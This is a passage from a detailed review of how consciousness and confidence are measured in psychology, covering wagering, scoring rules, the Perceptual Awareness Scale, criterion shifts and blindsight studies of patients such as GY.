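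One proposed explanation is that the prospect of a high wager may interfere with how people monitor their own performance on difficult trials. If so, we would expect it to interfere with reading the words too, but it did not. Whatever the cause, these people would have appeared to have much poorer insight in an experiment that used only the £10 stake than in one that used only the £1 stake.

Loss aversion probably doesn't explain every low bet. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* describes a version of the Iowa gambling task in which researchers measured each person's risk aversion and used it to predict their bets. Risk aversion explained only part of the gap between choosing well and betting well. People's risk aversion in the task was also unrelated to their risk aversion in a separate test, so researchers may not be able to correct for it with a questionnaire.

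### Are bets more sensitive than ratings?

Even a biased measure would be useful if it separated correct answers from errors better than the alternatives. Dienes and Seth tested this in the experiment with letter strings and sweets, where one group bet low more often than the other said "guess". They calculated each group's type-2 d′, which measures how well high confidence distinguished correct answers from errors. It was 0.33 for the people who bet and 0.46 for those who said "guess" or "sure". The difference could easily be due to chance, but the data rule out a large advantage for betting. At the end of the 95% confidence interval that most favors betting, the bettors' score is only 0.16 higher.

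There is no sign that people revealed more when they bet cash instead of sweets, even though sweets may seem too trivial to motivate anyone. When Persaud and his colleagues used real money with letter strings, accuracy was 8 percentage points higher after high bets than after low ones. With sweets, the gap was about 11 points.

Dienes and Seth also asked most of the participants what they would pay for one of ten tickets in a lottery with a £10 prize, and then with a £100 prize. Someone who cares only about expected winnings would pay £1 and £10, and someone who dislikes risk would pay less. Among participants who bet, the amount they would pay correlated with type-2 d′ at 0.52, so people who disliked risk more tended to appear to have less conscious knowledge. Among those who gave ratings, the correlation was −0.28, which was not statistically significant. The groups had only 30 and 20 people,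 but the difference between the correlations was significant.

### Betting without the risk of losing

Schurger and Sher had proposed letting people choose between being paid for a correct answer and being paid according to chance, such as a coin flip. Dienes and Seth tried a version of this, which they called no-loss gambling, with another 30 students. After judging each string, the student shuffled two cards, one of which was worth a sweet, and picked one without looking. She could then bet on her judgment or on the card. She got a sweet if she won the bet and lost nothing otherwise.

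This removes the effect of risk aversion because both bets have the same two outcomes. Say a sweet is worth *u* to her and no sweet is worth 0. If she thinks her judgment has probability *p* of being right, betting on it is worth *pu*, and betting on the card is worth 0.5*u*. She should therefore bet on her judgment if *p* is more than 0.5, whatever the value of *u*, and she never has to weigh a gain against a loss.

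The cards also make the meaning of "guess" clear. The usual objection to the guessing criterion, that a "guess" may hide a little confidence, is harder to make about someone who would just as soon bet on a shuffled card. Dienes and Seth told people to choose the card if they didn't care which bet they made. The three methods gave these results:

| Method | Share of low-confidence answers | Extra accuracy with high confidence |
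|---|---|---|
| Bet one or two sweets | 63% | 10.5 points |
| Say "guess" or "sure" | 46% | 15.2 points |
| Bet on a card or on the judgment | 28% | 17 points |

People were least cautious with the cards. The accuracy gap was about the same as with ratings and larger than with ordinary bets, though the difference from ordinary bets was not quite significant. When people chose the card, their judgments were still right 58% of the time, which is above chance. This is better evidence of unconscious knowledge than the good performance on low bets in the 2007 experiments, because neither loss aversion nor a loose use of the word "guess" can easily explain it. But 58% is much lower than the 78% in the earlier experiment, although the strings and participants were different.

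Risk aversion correlated at only 0.04 with the accuracy gap in this experiment. Dienes and Seth conclude that they can rule out any correlation above 0.11, but that seems too strong, because the usual 95% interval with 30 people would run from about −0.32 to 0.39. The bet's design is a better reason than this correlation to think that risk aversion doesn't matter. People may still misunderstand chance, as Dienes and Seth acknowledge, and someone who thinks a card is "due" to win will bet on it for the wrong reason.

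Researchers could also use no-loss gambling with young children and animals, but betting well doesn't prove that the subject is aware of knowing anything. Dienes and Seth note that animals might learn to gamble well without awareness, as simple learning algorithms can.

### Graded bets and scoring rules

When someone chooses between betting on her own judgment and betting on a card with a 50% chance of winning, the choice shows only whether she is more than 50% sure. To get a percentage, researchers can use a method called matching probability. A participant states the lowest chance of winning a lottery that she would accept in place of a bet on her own answer. The experimenter then draws a random percentage. If it is lower than the one she stated, she wins a prize if her answer is correct. If it is higher, she gets a lottery ticket with that chance of winning the same prize.

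Her best strategy is to report her true confidence. If she is 70% sure but says 50%, the experimenter might draw 60%, and she would have to swap a 70% chance of the prize for a 60% one. If she says 90%, the experimenter might draw 80%, and she would be left with her 70% chance when she could have had 80%. Because the prize is always the same, her attitude to risk doesn't matter.

Economists call methods like this incentive-compatible, meaning that people do best by telling the truth. An older approach is to pay people according to a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest expected payment for an honest probability. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* uses the quadratic scoring rule:

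points = 100 × [1 − (outcome − confidence)²]

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. A woman who is 70% sure and says so gets 91 points if she is right and 51 if she is wrong, for an average of 79. If she says 90%, she gets 99 or 19, and her average falls to 75. If she says 50%, she gets 75 either way. The honest answer has the highest average, but by saying 50% she avoids all risk and gives up only 4 points on average. The rule therefore rewards honesty only in people who don't mind risk, and loss aversion or risk aversion can distort the answers much as they distort bets.

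Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, compared three ways of measuring confidence: matching probability, the quadratic rule and plain ratings. They had 113 people judge which of two circles contained more dots, with a different group using each method. Under the quadratic rule, people chose from a list of payments without seeing any percentages, and 65% of their choices corresponded to a confidence of exactly 50% or exactly 100%. Risk aversion can explain the cluster at 50%, but not the one at 100%. The other two methods produced about half as many answers at these two values.

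Massoni and colleagues recommend matching probability because it came closest to the confidence an ideal observer would have. This is a reasonable test of whether people's answers fit signal detection theory, but a person's actual confidence may differ from an ideal observer's, and a good measure should show the difference. The comparison with plain ratings was also a little unfair, because the rating scale started at 75% and many people left it there. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well under all three methods, with the average area under the type-2 curve 0.06 or 0.07 below the ideal observer's.

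Incentive-compatible methods can also fail because people don't understand them. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* describes a rule that gives people a better chance of winning a fixed prize when their predictions are more accurate, so risk aversion should again make no difference. When Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson gave people clear information about the incentives in *Belief Elicitation* (2020), more than 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. People were most truthful when the researchers left out the numerical details of the incentives. The later version, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), reports that the errors lean towards the middle of the scale, which would make people look less sure than they are.

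### Does payment change confidence itself?

Economists sometimes dismiss unpaid ratings as "cheap talk". *Reducing cheap talk?* (Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf, 2025) tested whether paying people improves their predictions of their own memory. In two experiments, with 128 and 129 participants, people saw 60 words and said how likely they were to recall each one. Half the participants could win or lose up to 5 cents on each prediction. Everyone also earned money for the words they recalled, at a rate designed to stop them from deliberately forgetting words to make a prediction come true.

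In the first experiment, the average prediction was 50% with payment and 38% without it, but payment had no significant effect on how many words people recalled. The unpaid group was well calibrated, and the paid group was overconfident by 14 percentage points. Payment also made predictions better at separating remembered words from forgotten ones, raising the correlation from 0.35 to 0.46. In the second experiment, this improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and the paid group was still overconfident, by 9 points.

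The payment rule in these experiments was improper because the reward or penalty grew in a straight line as predictions moved away from 50%. To maximize their winnings, people should have predicted 100% for any word they were more likely than not to recall, and 0% for the rest. A choice between a high and a low bet has the same flaw. But this flaw doesn't obviously explain the overconfidence, because people recalled fewer than half of the words. If they had expected this and followed the best strategy, most of their predictions would have been 0%.

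A more likely explanation is that the prospect of winning makes people feel more confident. Hoven, Brunner and colleagues report in *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that possible gains raise confidence judgments and possible losses lower them. *Robust valence-induced biases on motor response and confidence in human reinforcement learning* combines six experiments in which 108 people learned by trial and error which choices win money and which avoid losing it. They were also less confident when trying to avoid losses, although they performed about equally well.

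The chance of losing money can lower the confidence people report even when they have an incentive to report it honestly. *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* found this effect with both plain ratings and matching probability, a method that provides such an incentive. If the chance of losing money has already made people less sure, an honest report will be lower too.

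## Is being sure the same as seeing clearly?

Ratings and bets both concern whether an answer is right, but researchers who study consciousness often want to know what the person saw. The two can differ, since someone who knows that nine cards in ten are red can be 90% sure of the next card's color before she sees it. Many researchers still use confidence ratings to measure visual experience. *Deflating inflation* notes that ratings of confidence and visibility usually correlate, and suggests that in some experiments they may differ only in name.

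### The Perceptual Awareness Scale

The main alternative is the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which Ramsøy and Overgaard introduced in 2004. *Measuring consciousness* (Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues, 2010) describes how five participants made up their own scale for how clearly they saw briefly flashed shapes. They could use as many steps as they liked, and all five settled on four: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and an absolutely clear image. According to *Seeing without Seeing?*, a glimpse meant that something was there but the person had no idea what it was, and an almost clear image meant that the person thought they knew.

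Someone who glimpses something but has no idea what it was should therefore choose the second step for visibility and the lowest for confidence. Researchers can also use the scale when no answer is correct, such as when people look at a drawing they can see in two ways.

But Schmidt and Biafora point out that three of the scale's four original descriptions mention confidence. At the lowest step, for example, all answers seem like mere guesses, and at the highest, the person has no doubt about her answer.

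### Three scales for one task

Sandberg and colleagues compared the scale with confidence ratings and wagers. On each trial, a circle, square, diamond or triangle appeared for 16 to 192 milliseconds, then a mask made up of all four shapes replaced it. People had to say which shape had appeared, so guesses would be right 25% of the time.

The 36 participants were split into three groups of 12, and each group used a different four-point scale after every answer. One group rated their experience from "no experience" to "a clear experience". Another rated their confidence from "not confident at all" to "very confident". The third bet €5, €10, €15 or €20 of imaginary money. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but their ratings did:

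| | Visibility | Confidence | Wager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the lowest rating | 27.9% | 36.6% | 42.0% |
| Duration from which that accuracy was above chance | 80 ms | 64 ms | 48 ms |
| Increase in the odds of being right per scale point | 6.3 times | 3.8 times | 3.9 times |

Suppose people are right half the time at a given rating. Based on the last row, they would be right about 86% of the time at a rating one point higher on the visibility scale, and about 80% of the time at one point higher on either of the other two scales.

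People also used the middle of the visibility scale more than the middle of the betting scale. At 80 milliseconds, the most common visibility rating was a vague experience, and at 96 it was an almost clear one. Bets of €10 or €15 were rare.

All three groups met the guessing criterion, which indicates unconscious knowledge unless their scales missed some conscious knowledge. Psychologists call a measure exhaustive if it misses no conscious knowledge, and exclusive if it counts no unconscious knowledge as conscious. Sandberg and colleagues reason that, other things being equal, the most exhaustive scale is the one on which people seem to have the least unconscious knowledge. In their experiment, this was the visibility scale. They suggest that people can tell a faint experience from none before they are willing to report any confidence in their answer.

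This argument works only if the three scales are equally exclusive. Suppose people chose "a vague experience" whenever they noticed a flicker, even if they had no conscious idea of the shape. Any unconscious knowledge they had on those trials would no longer raise accuracy at the lowest rating, so that accuracy would fall towards 25%. The scale would then look more exhaustive because it was less exclusive.

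### Seeing something and seeing a square

In *Measuring any conscious content versus measuring the relevant conscious content*, Dienes and Seth (2010) accept that visibility ratings predicted accuracy well, but object that someone who is shown a square and is aware only of a flash has not consciously seen a square. She can truthfully report a glimpse even if her knowledge of the shape is entirely unconscious. Her visibility ratings could still predict her accuracy, because a stimulus that gives her a better glimpse probably also gives her more unconscious information.

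The main example is an experiment by Perrig and Eckstein, who made figures by joining the top half of a written word to its own mirror image. People saw each figure for 750 milliseconds and then completed a word from its beginning. The hidden words influenced their completions, even among people who said they had noticed only odd shapes. These people saw the figures clearly, so they would presumably have given the highest visibility rating. But if asked which word a figure contained, they would have said they were guessing. Confidence ratings would therefore have been a better guide to whether they knew about the word.

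Dienes and Seth admit that confidence ratings can also fail. A person might consciously see a detail and use it to choose an answer, but believe it didn't help. She would then say she was guessing, even though everything she used was conscious. Dienes and Seth think this is unlikely with simple shapes, because anyone who sees a corner knows the shape isn't a circle.

Timmermans, Sandberg and colleagues replied in *Partial awareness distinguishes between measuring conscious perception and conscious content* (2010). They imagine showing one of the mirrored words to someone who knows no English. The word would not influence her, but she would see the figure as clearly as anyone else. They distinguish this visual experience from the concept a person forms from it, such as "square" or a particular word. On their account, visibility ratings measure the experience, while confidence ratings and wagers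 measure whether the person has formed the concept. A person may see part of a square without recognizing it as a square, and that part may still steer her towards the right answer. They conclude that the best measure depends on the research question.

This is a reasonable position, but it weakens the original result. If the scales measure different things, lower accuracy at the visibility scale's bottom step doesn't make that scale a better measure of what the others measure. We also can't tell from the data whether the glimpses helped people choose the right shape or only accompanied unconscious perception of it, since both accounts predict that people answer more accurately when their glimpses are clearer.

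Schmidt and Biafora argue that researchers should ask a more specific question, about the feature that matters for the task. For instance, people could rate how clearly they saw that a shape was one color rather than another. Schmidt and colleagues note that Ramsøy and Overgaard did something similar when they introduced their scale, with separate ratings for color, shape and position. Schmidt and Biafora also doubt that one measure can be more exhaustive than another. They define an exhaustive measure as one that responds to every change in the relevant conscious information, however small, so a measure is either exhaustive or not. They think no realistic measure is exhaustive.

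### Asking both questions on every trial

Sandberg and colleagues gave each group only one scale, so they could not measure how often the same person was sure of something she had barely seen. In *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence*, Rausch and Zehetleitner (2016) asked 20 people about both visibility and confidence on every trial. A faint striped pattern appeared for 200 milliseconds, and people said whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical. They then rated how clearly they had seen the pattern and how confident they were in their answer. Half the group rated confidence first.

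People were often at least somewhat confident about stripes they said they had hardly seen. When their visibility rating was in the bottom quarter of the scale, their confidence was in the bottom quarter only 62% of the time. They almost never reported low confidence about stripes they said they had seen better. When their confidence was in the bottom quarter, their visibility rating was there too 96% of the time.

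Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than visibility did. On a measure similar to meta-d′, confidence scored 1.2 and visibility 0.5. Sandberg and colleagues found the opposite. The wording of the scales may partly explain the difference. The Perceptual Awareness Scale has a step for a bare feeling that something appeared, and its original descriptions mention certainty, whereas Rausch and Zehetleitner asked only about clarity. Rausch and Zehetleitner also used different stimuli and told people about their errors after each trial.

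Visibility ratings did better at tracking contrast when people answered wrongly. Their correlation with contrast was 0.20 for those answers, compared with 0.05 for confidence. The evidence for this difference is modest, but the difference is plausible. Someone may see a higher-contrast pattern more clearly and still misjudge the direction of its stripes, so a visibility rating can be informative about what they saw even if it doesn't help predict their accuracy.

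### Changing confidence without changing what people see

Neither experiment had a separate check on what people experienced. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues added one in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025) by having people reproduce what they saw. On each trial, a line appeared for half a second. On two thirds of trials, people said whether it was shorter or longer than a reference line and whether their confidence was high or low. On the rest, they used a mouse to adjust another line to match the one they had just seen. While looking at the line, they did not know which task would follow.

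The researchers tried to bias people towards "long" in one half of the experiment and towards "short" in the other. They did this in three ways, each with a different group:

- One group saw lines with arrowheads at the ends, which make a line look longer or shorter depending on which way they point. This is the Müller-Lyer illusion.
- For another group, long lines were three times as common as short ones, or the reverse. The researchers told people which were more common.
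- In the third group, wrongly saying "long" cost five points and wrongly saying "short" cost one, or the reverse.

To measure the effect on choices, the researchers found the length at which people were equally likely to say "short" and "long". For confidence, they found the length at which people were least sure, and for reproduction, the length that people reproduced as equal to the reference. They then compared these lengths between the two halves of the experiment. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, based on 204 people. It shows choice and confidence separately for two experiments, one in which people gave both with a single key press and another in which they rated their confidence afterwards. The figures for reproduction combine the two experiments.

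| | Choice | Confidence | Reproduced length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion | 0.79 and 1.00 | 0.74 and 0.81 | 1.17 |
| Unequal base rates | 1.16 and 1.19 | 0.45 and 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Unequal penalties | 1.72 and 1.51 | 0.61 and 0.42 | −0.09 |

All three manipulations shifted both choices and confidence, but only the illusion changed the length people reproduced. Reproduction isn't a perfect measure of experience either, since earlier trials can bias it. But if the base rates or penalties had changed how long the lines looked, some other bias would have had to cancel the change almost exactly in both groups, which is unlikely.

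The manipulations also differed in how strongly they affected choice and confidence. Measured in pixels, the illusion shifted confidence more than choice, with a d of 0.42 for the difference. Base rates and penalties shifted choice more than confidence, with differences of 0.41 and 0.62. (The illusion's effect on confidence looks slightly smaller in the table because people varied more in how far their confidence shifted, which lowers Cohen's d.)

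Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues suggest that comparing the two shifts could help distinguish a change in experience from a change in how people decide. So far, their suggestion rests on a single illusion. Many of the participants were psychology students, who may have recognized the illusion and corrected their choices but not their confidence. This alone could explain why the illusion affected their choices less than their confidence.

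### Visibility ratings can shift too

Asking about visibility doesn't remove the problem. In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (2025), Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues had people look for a faint square in a rapid series of textures and respond on the Perceptual Awareness Scale. In some blocks, they penalized people for false alarms, which meant reporting any experience when there was no square. In others, they penalized them for misses, which meant reporting no experience when there was one. Across 26 people, the criterion shifted from 0.60 when the penalty was for false alarms to −0.59 when it was for misses, while d′ fell only from 1.59 to 1.29. These averages imply that people reported at least a glimpse on roughly 8% of the trials without a square when the penalty was for false alarms, and on 48% when it was for misses. The penalties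 more likely changed what people were willing to call a glimpse than how often they had one.

In *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, Sandberg and Overgaard (2025) reply that they never claimed the scale was immune to such shifts. They argue that punishment could distort almost any psychological test, including a personality test that penalized people for seeming extraverted. They also object to telling people to choose the lowest step only if they were "100% convinced" that no square had appeared, which sounds more like a question about confidence.

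In *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues concede that some people might have misread that sentence, but doubt that this changed the outcome. They add that criteria also shift without penalties, for example when targets become more common. The objection to the instruction seems fair, and the experiment can't show how large the shifts are in ordinary use. But it does show that people can change their visibility ratings a great deal when they have a reason to, even after being told to report only what they see.

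### Deciding what to measure

Some of the confidence shifts in the line experiment were sensible. Suppose three quarters of the lines are long, and a woman sees one that looks exactly as long as the reference. "Long" is then 75% likely to be right, so if she says "long" and is 75% sure, her confidence is a sound estimate. But it is a poor measure of her experience, because nothing she saw favored "long" over "short".

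Penalties can have an even larger effect. Suppose she loses five points for wrongly answering "long" and one for wrongly answering "short", and she thinks there is an 80% chance the line was long. She would lose one point on average by answering "long" and 0.8 by answering "short", so she should say "short" and be only 20% sure that she is right. With equal penalties, she would have said "long" and been 80% sure. The penalties carry no information about the line, but they can change which answer she gives, and so how likely it is to be right. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues, by contrast, treat the penalties as irrelevant to whether an answer is correct.

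Researchers therefore have to decide what they want to measure before judging which measure is better. They should ask about a person's confidence if they want to know how likely she thinks she is to be right. To find out how long the line looked to her, they would do better to have her reproduce it, even if the result predicts her accuracy less well. Choosing the measure that best predicts accuracy would penalize her for ignoring the base rates and simply describing what she saw.

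## Does blindsight show accurate judgment without confidence?

Healthy people who say they saw nothing usually do little better than chance when they guess what was shown. People with blindsight can guess much more accurately about stimuli in the part of their visual field where they say they see nothing. That part is affected by damage to the primary visual cortex, the main entry point for visual signals to the cortex.

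Silvanto (2015) credits the first report of blindsight to Pöppel and colleagues, who found in 1973 that patients could move their eyes towards lights in the blind area. Larry Weiskrantz, who named the condition, soon tested a man known as DB. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, DB's eye movements matched the position of a light only weakly, but he could point to it accurately and tell an X from an O. In later experiments described by Scientific American, DB had to say which of two periods contained a faint stimulus. He was right 87% of the time in his blind field and about half the time in his sighted field, where the task felt harder. He said he was just guessing in the blind field. If he meant this literally, his judgments there were accurate even though he had no confidence in them.

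Much of the debate concerns GY, who lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex in a traffic accident at age eight. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, quotes him as saying, "I've lost all the vision to my right." In some experiments, however, GY judged the direction of movement on that side almost perfectly.

GY sometimes reports being aware of something. In type 1 blindsight, patients deny any awareness of a stimulus, while in type 2 they have a vague feeling that something happened. The same person can have both, depending on the stimulus. Type 2 is common with fast or high-contrast movement, which GY once compared to "a black shadow moving on a black background", as Brogaard and Gatzia report in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*.

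A feeling of this kind doesn't always help patients answer correctly. Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022), in *The nature of blindsight*, describe patients who can sense when a stimulus is present but perform at chance in forced-choice tests. Half of the patients in one group showed this pattern, which the researchers named blindsense. Its status is still disputed.

### One sensitivity, two criteria

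Doctors map a blind field by asking the patient to press a button whenever they see a light. This is a yes-or-no test, so the result depends on the patient's criterion as well as their sensitivity. In a typical forced-choice test, a light appears in one of two intervals and the patient has to say which. They can choose the interval that gave them more evidence, without deciding how much evidence is enough to count as seeing.

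Suppose a man has a d′ of 1 for a faint light, and half the trials in the yes-or-no test are blank. The table shows what he would do with a neutral criterion of 0 and with a very cautious criterion of 2.

| Test | Says "yes" to a light | Says "yes" to a blank | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, criterion 2 | 7% | 0.6% | 53% |
| Yes or no, criterion 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| Which interval? | – | – | 76% |

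With the cautious criterion, he looks blind in the first test and capable in the last, although his eyesight is the same in both. If he also has a faint experience of the light on most trials but doesn't call it "seeing", there is no unconscious vision to explain.

Azzopardi and Cowey tested GY for this kind of caution in *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998). His criterion was about 2 when he had to say whether a white disc was present, and about 0 when he had to choose which of two intervals contained it. The bias also disappeared when they told him to guess whenever he wasn't sure. Caution therefore explains at least part of the difference between what GY reports and what he can do.

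To test whether a reluctance to say "yes" fully explains the gap between GY's forced-choice and yes-or-no results, researchers compared his sensitivity (d′) in the two tests. In the forced choice, people compare two intervals and so have more evidence to use. In theory, the usual formula for d′ should therefore give a value √2 (about 1.41) times higher than in a yes-or-no test. GY's results fitted this rule for moving bars and dots. For stationary gratings, which are patterns of stripes, he did better in the forced choice than the rule predicts at all four contrasts tested.

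An unstable criterion can produce that result, though a cautious one can't. If the man in the example moves his criterion at random from trial to trial, by as much as his evidence varies, his yes-or-no d′ will appear to be 0.71 instead of 1. His forced choices won't change, because they don't depend on the criterion. Azzopardi and Cowey later proposed this explanation themselves, and found signs of it in how GY's answers depended on previous trials.

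Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, also found a difference in sensitivity between the two kinds of test. Their monkeys were biased towards "yes", perhaps because of how they had to respond. So the difference can occur without a cautious criterion, though the monkeys' criteria may also have been unstable.

### The case for degraded conscious vision

Phillips argues that patients with blindsight have a single, conscious signal that is weak and unlike normal vision, and that they are very reluctant to report it. If so, they should report more awareness when researchers give them a reason to lower their criterion for reporting it. In an experiment by Stoerig and Barth, the patient GY almost never pressed a button for lights in his blind field when asked to press if he saw something. When asked to press if he was "aware" of something, he responded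 across large parts of the blind field. Weiskrantz had seen an even larger change in another patient, EY.

When researchers told GY where a black circle would appear, he detected it on 98% of trials at one location and 97% at another. He reported awareness on 65% and 62% of those trials, respectively, and said he was "seeing a lot". Phillips takes this to show that the same stimulus can produce a report of awareness or a denial. But knowing where to attend could have changed what GY experienced as well as what he was willing to report.

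The response scale can also affect the results. Overgaard and colleagues tested GR, a woman with damage to her left visual cortex, first with a choice of "seen" or "not seen" and then with the four-step Perceptual Awareness Scale. In each test, she correctly identified 18 of 33 stimuli in her damaged field, according to the results reproduced by Brogaard and Gatzia. With two options, she said "not seen" 26 times and identified 12 of those stimuli correctly. With four, she chose "not seen" only three times and misidentified all three stimuli. She was right on 15 of the 18 stimuli she rated as clear or almost clear, and on 3 of the other 15. Her apparent unconscious vision mostly disappeared when she had more ways to describe what she saw, but GR is only one patient and the numbers are small.

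Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli. But they argue that awareness explains good performance only if it includes the feature the patient is judging, or at least a clue to it. One patient in a study that Phillips cites reported awareness on more than half of trials, yet performed at chance on four of five tasks. Merely sensing that something appeared would explain why GY presses a button when "aware", but not how he can tell which way something is moving.

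A feeling can give a blindsight patient a clue to the right answer. Brogaard and Gatzia describe experiments in which GY could say whether a patch was red or green when it appeared suddenly. He said he judged the color by the strength of the feeling he had when the patch appeared. When the color appeared gradually, he had no such feeling and couldn't name it. They conclude that GY perceived the color unconsciously, since he experienced only the feeling. They may be right about the color, but his correct answers still depended on a conscious feeling. To that extent the result fits Phillips's account, and it also shows that a patient may have conscious grounds for an answer without seeing the feature he is asked about.

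### Matching accuracy across GY's visual fields

Awareness, confidence and accuracy all tend to fall as a stimulus gets harder to see. A patient who reports less awareness in the blind field may therefore just have less information there. In one study, GY had to say where a grating had *not* appeared. In his blind field, at high contrast, he wrongly chose its actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was trying to find it (64%). The researchers concluded that he couldn't use the information deliberately because it was unconscious. Phillips replies that GY may have chosen the location with the stronger signal by default, and switched only when he was sure he had seen something. GY also had much less information in his blind field than in his normal field, where he could find the grating 95% of the time.

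*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (Thorat and Chopra, 2026) describes a better controlled experiment from 2011. Persaud and colleagues showed GY a vertical and a horizontal grating, one above the other, and asked which was on top. They made the gratings much fainter in his normal field than in his blind field, so that he would be about equally accurate in both. In some blocks he said whether he had seen the gratings, and in others he could bet on his answer or on a coin flip.

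| | Normal field | Blind field |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 79% |
| Reported seeing the gratings | 43% | 3% |
| Bet on his own answer | 66% | 69% |
| Correlation between betting and accuracy | 0.52 | 0.30 |

Confidence usually tracks accuracy less well on harder tasks, so a lower correlation in the blind field would mean little without matched accuracy. In this study, the task was slightly easier in the blind field. Persaud and colleagues also compared a restricted range of contrasts at which GY was more accurate in his blind field, and the correlation was still lower there, at 0.25 compared with 0.45 in the normal field.

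Judged by how often he bet on his answers, GY was as confident in his blind field as in his normal field, although he said he saw the gratings on only 3% of blind-field trials. But he was worse at choosing which answers to bet on. The averages imply that he bet on about 80% of his correct answers and 22% of his errors in his normal field, compared with 76% and 42% in his blind field. The area under the type-2 curve, estimated from a single point for each field, is about 0.79 for the normal field and 0.67 for the blind one. When he preferred the coin flip, his own answer would have been right about 61% of the time in his blind field and 45% in his normal field. So he seems to have had some accurate judgment without confidence, but only on a minority of trials and with modest accuracy.

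Michel and Lau propose that GY knew he generally did well in his blind field but couldn't tell when he was doing well. This seems plausible, since he had taken part in such experiments for years. He had bet high only about half the time in the 2007 wagering study, but loss aversion was more likely to hold him back there.

Phillips objects that the study's measure doesn't separate how well bets track accuracy from a general willingness to bet, and that GY would have done best by betting on himself every time. Michel and Lau reply that he bet equally often in both visual fields, so a difference in willingness can't explain the result. They seem right about this comparison. But Phillips also notes that confidence can track accuracy poorly because information decays or picks up noise after the decision, which could happen to a conscious signal too. Thorat and Chopra add that the link between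 awareness and metacognition rests mainly on this one study of one man. GY also has a small lesion in his right parietal cortex, and nobody knows how it affects him.

### Why would GY's criterion differ between fields?

If the evidence followed the same two distributions in both fields, GY would have needed about 1.7 standard deviations more evidence to say "seen" in his blind field than in his sighted one. Michel and Lau argue that tiredness, personality or a generally cautious strategy can't explain this difference, because GY gave both sets of reports in the same experiment. He may have expected to see nothing in his blind field, but Michel and Lau would then expect him to bet less there too.

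Phillips answers that equally accurate judgments can come from different experiences. A color-blind driver can use position to identify a red traffic light as accurately as anyone else. If GY's experience in his blind field differs in a similar way, he might trust it enough to bet on it but not call it seeing. Healthy people, too, are often confident in their judgments about stripes they say they hardly saw. Michel and Lau call this explanation ad hoc unless Phillips can say what makes the experience less visual. They also note that when researchers change a stimulus's speed, contrast or position within the blind field, GY's reports of awareness change without a matching change in his accuracy.

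Michel and Lau propose that people have two criteria. One is the usual response criterion for saying "seen". The other is a perceptual criterion, the amount of sensory activity the brain requires before a person experiences anything. This would explain why people don't keep having faint experiences of elephants, even though cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant. If brain damage leaves GY with a very high perceptual criterion, his visual signals could guide a forced choice without his seeing anything. On this view, his cautious reports are accurate.

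Signal detection theory can't distinguish these two criteria from a person's answers alone. Some shifts in the measured criterion seem to be perceptual, including those caused by visual illusions. In mice, researchers stimulated or suppressed cells in the primary visual cortex on unpredictable trials, which changed the animals' criterion with little effect on their sensitivity. The changes were probably too fast for the mice to have adopted a new strategy.

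Phillips already replies to this in his original paper. He doubts that the theory needs a perceptual criterion, and argues that one conscious signal with one response criterion is simpler. He also thinks that changing the instructions, such as from "see" to "aware", is much more likely to affect what patients report than what they experience. Both sides can accept this last point. If an instruction makes GY lower his response criterion below his perceptual one, he will start saying "aware" on trials when he experiences nothing, so more reports of awareness would be a sign of a looser criterion and not of hidden vision.

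The difference between stationary and moving stimuli fits Michel and Lau's account somewhat better than Phillips's. Michel and Lau suggest that GY's response criterion is stable for movement because he sometimes experiences it, and unstable for stationary gratings because he has no experience of them. Phillips suggests that patients lack the past experience in the blind field that would steady their criterion, but this doesn't explain why movement is different. Patients might use movement more in daily life, which would give them more experience of it, though Michel and Lau know of no evidence that they do.

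### A criterion left over from before the injury

Ko and Lau proposed a model of how such a high criterion could arise. In their model, the brain learns how strong its visual signals usually are and sets its criterion accordingly. Damage then weakens the signals, but the brain fails to update what it has learned.

Suppose that before an injury, evidence averages 0 for a blank screen and 4 for a light, with a standard deviation of 1, and the person says "yes" when it exceeds a criterion of 2. They miss only about 2% of lights. After the injury, the average for a light falls to 1. If the criterion stays at 2, they will say "yes" to only 16% of lights but will still be right 76% of the time in a forced choice. If the criterion moved to 0.5, halfway between the new averages, they would say "yes" to 69% of lights.

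According to Derrien and colleagues, Ko and Lau's model attributes patients' poor detection and their low, inaccurate confidence to the same metacognitive failure. The model fits GY's weaker correlation between betting and accuracy, but not his willingness to bet, since his confidence in 2011 was not low. *Deflating inflation* criticizes Ko and Lau more broadly for assuming without argument that criteria and confidence ratings reveal what patients experience. Explaining why GY says "no" so often doesn't by itself explain why he sees nothing, if he does see nothing.

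### Attempts to produce blindsight in healthy people

Since blindsight is rare, researchers have tried to produce something like it in people without brain damage. In 2006, Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham showed people a square or diamond followed by a mask. People identified the shape equally well whether the mask came 33 or 104 milliseconds later, but they reported less awareness of it at the shorter interval. Lau and Passingham called this relative blindsight because they were comparing awareness between two conditions.

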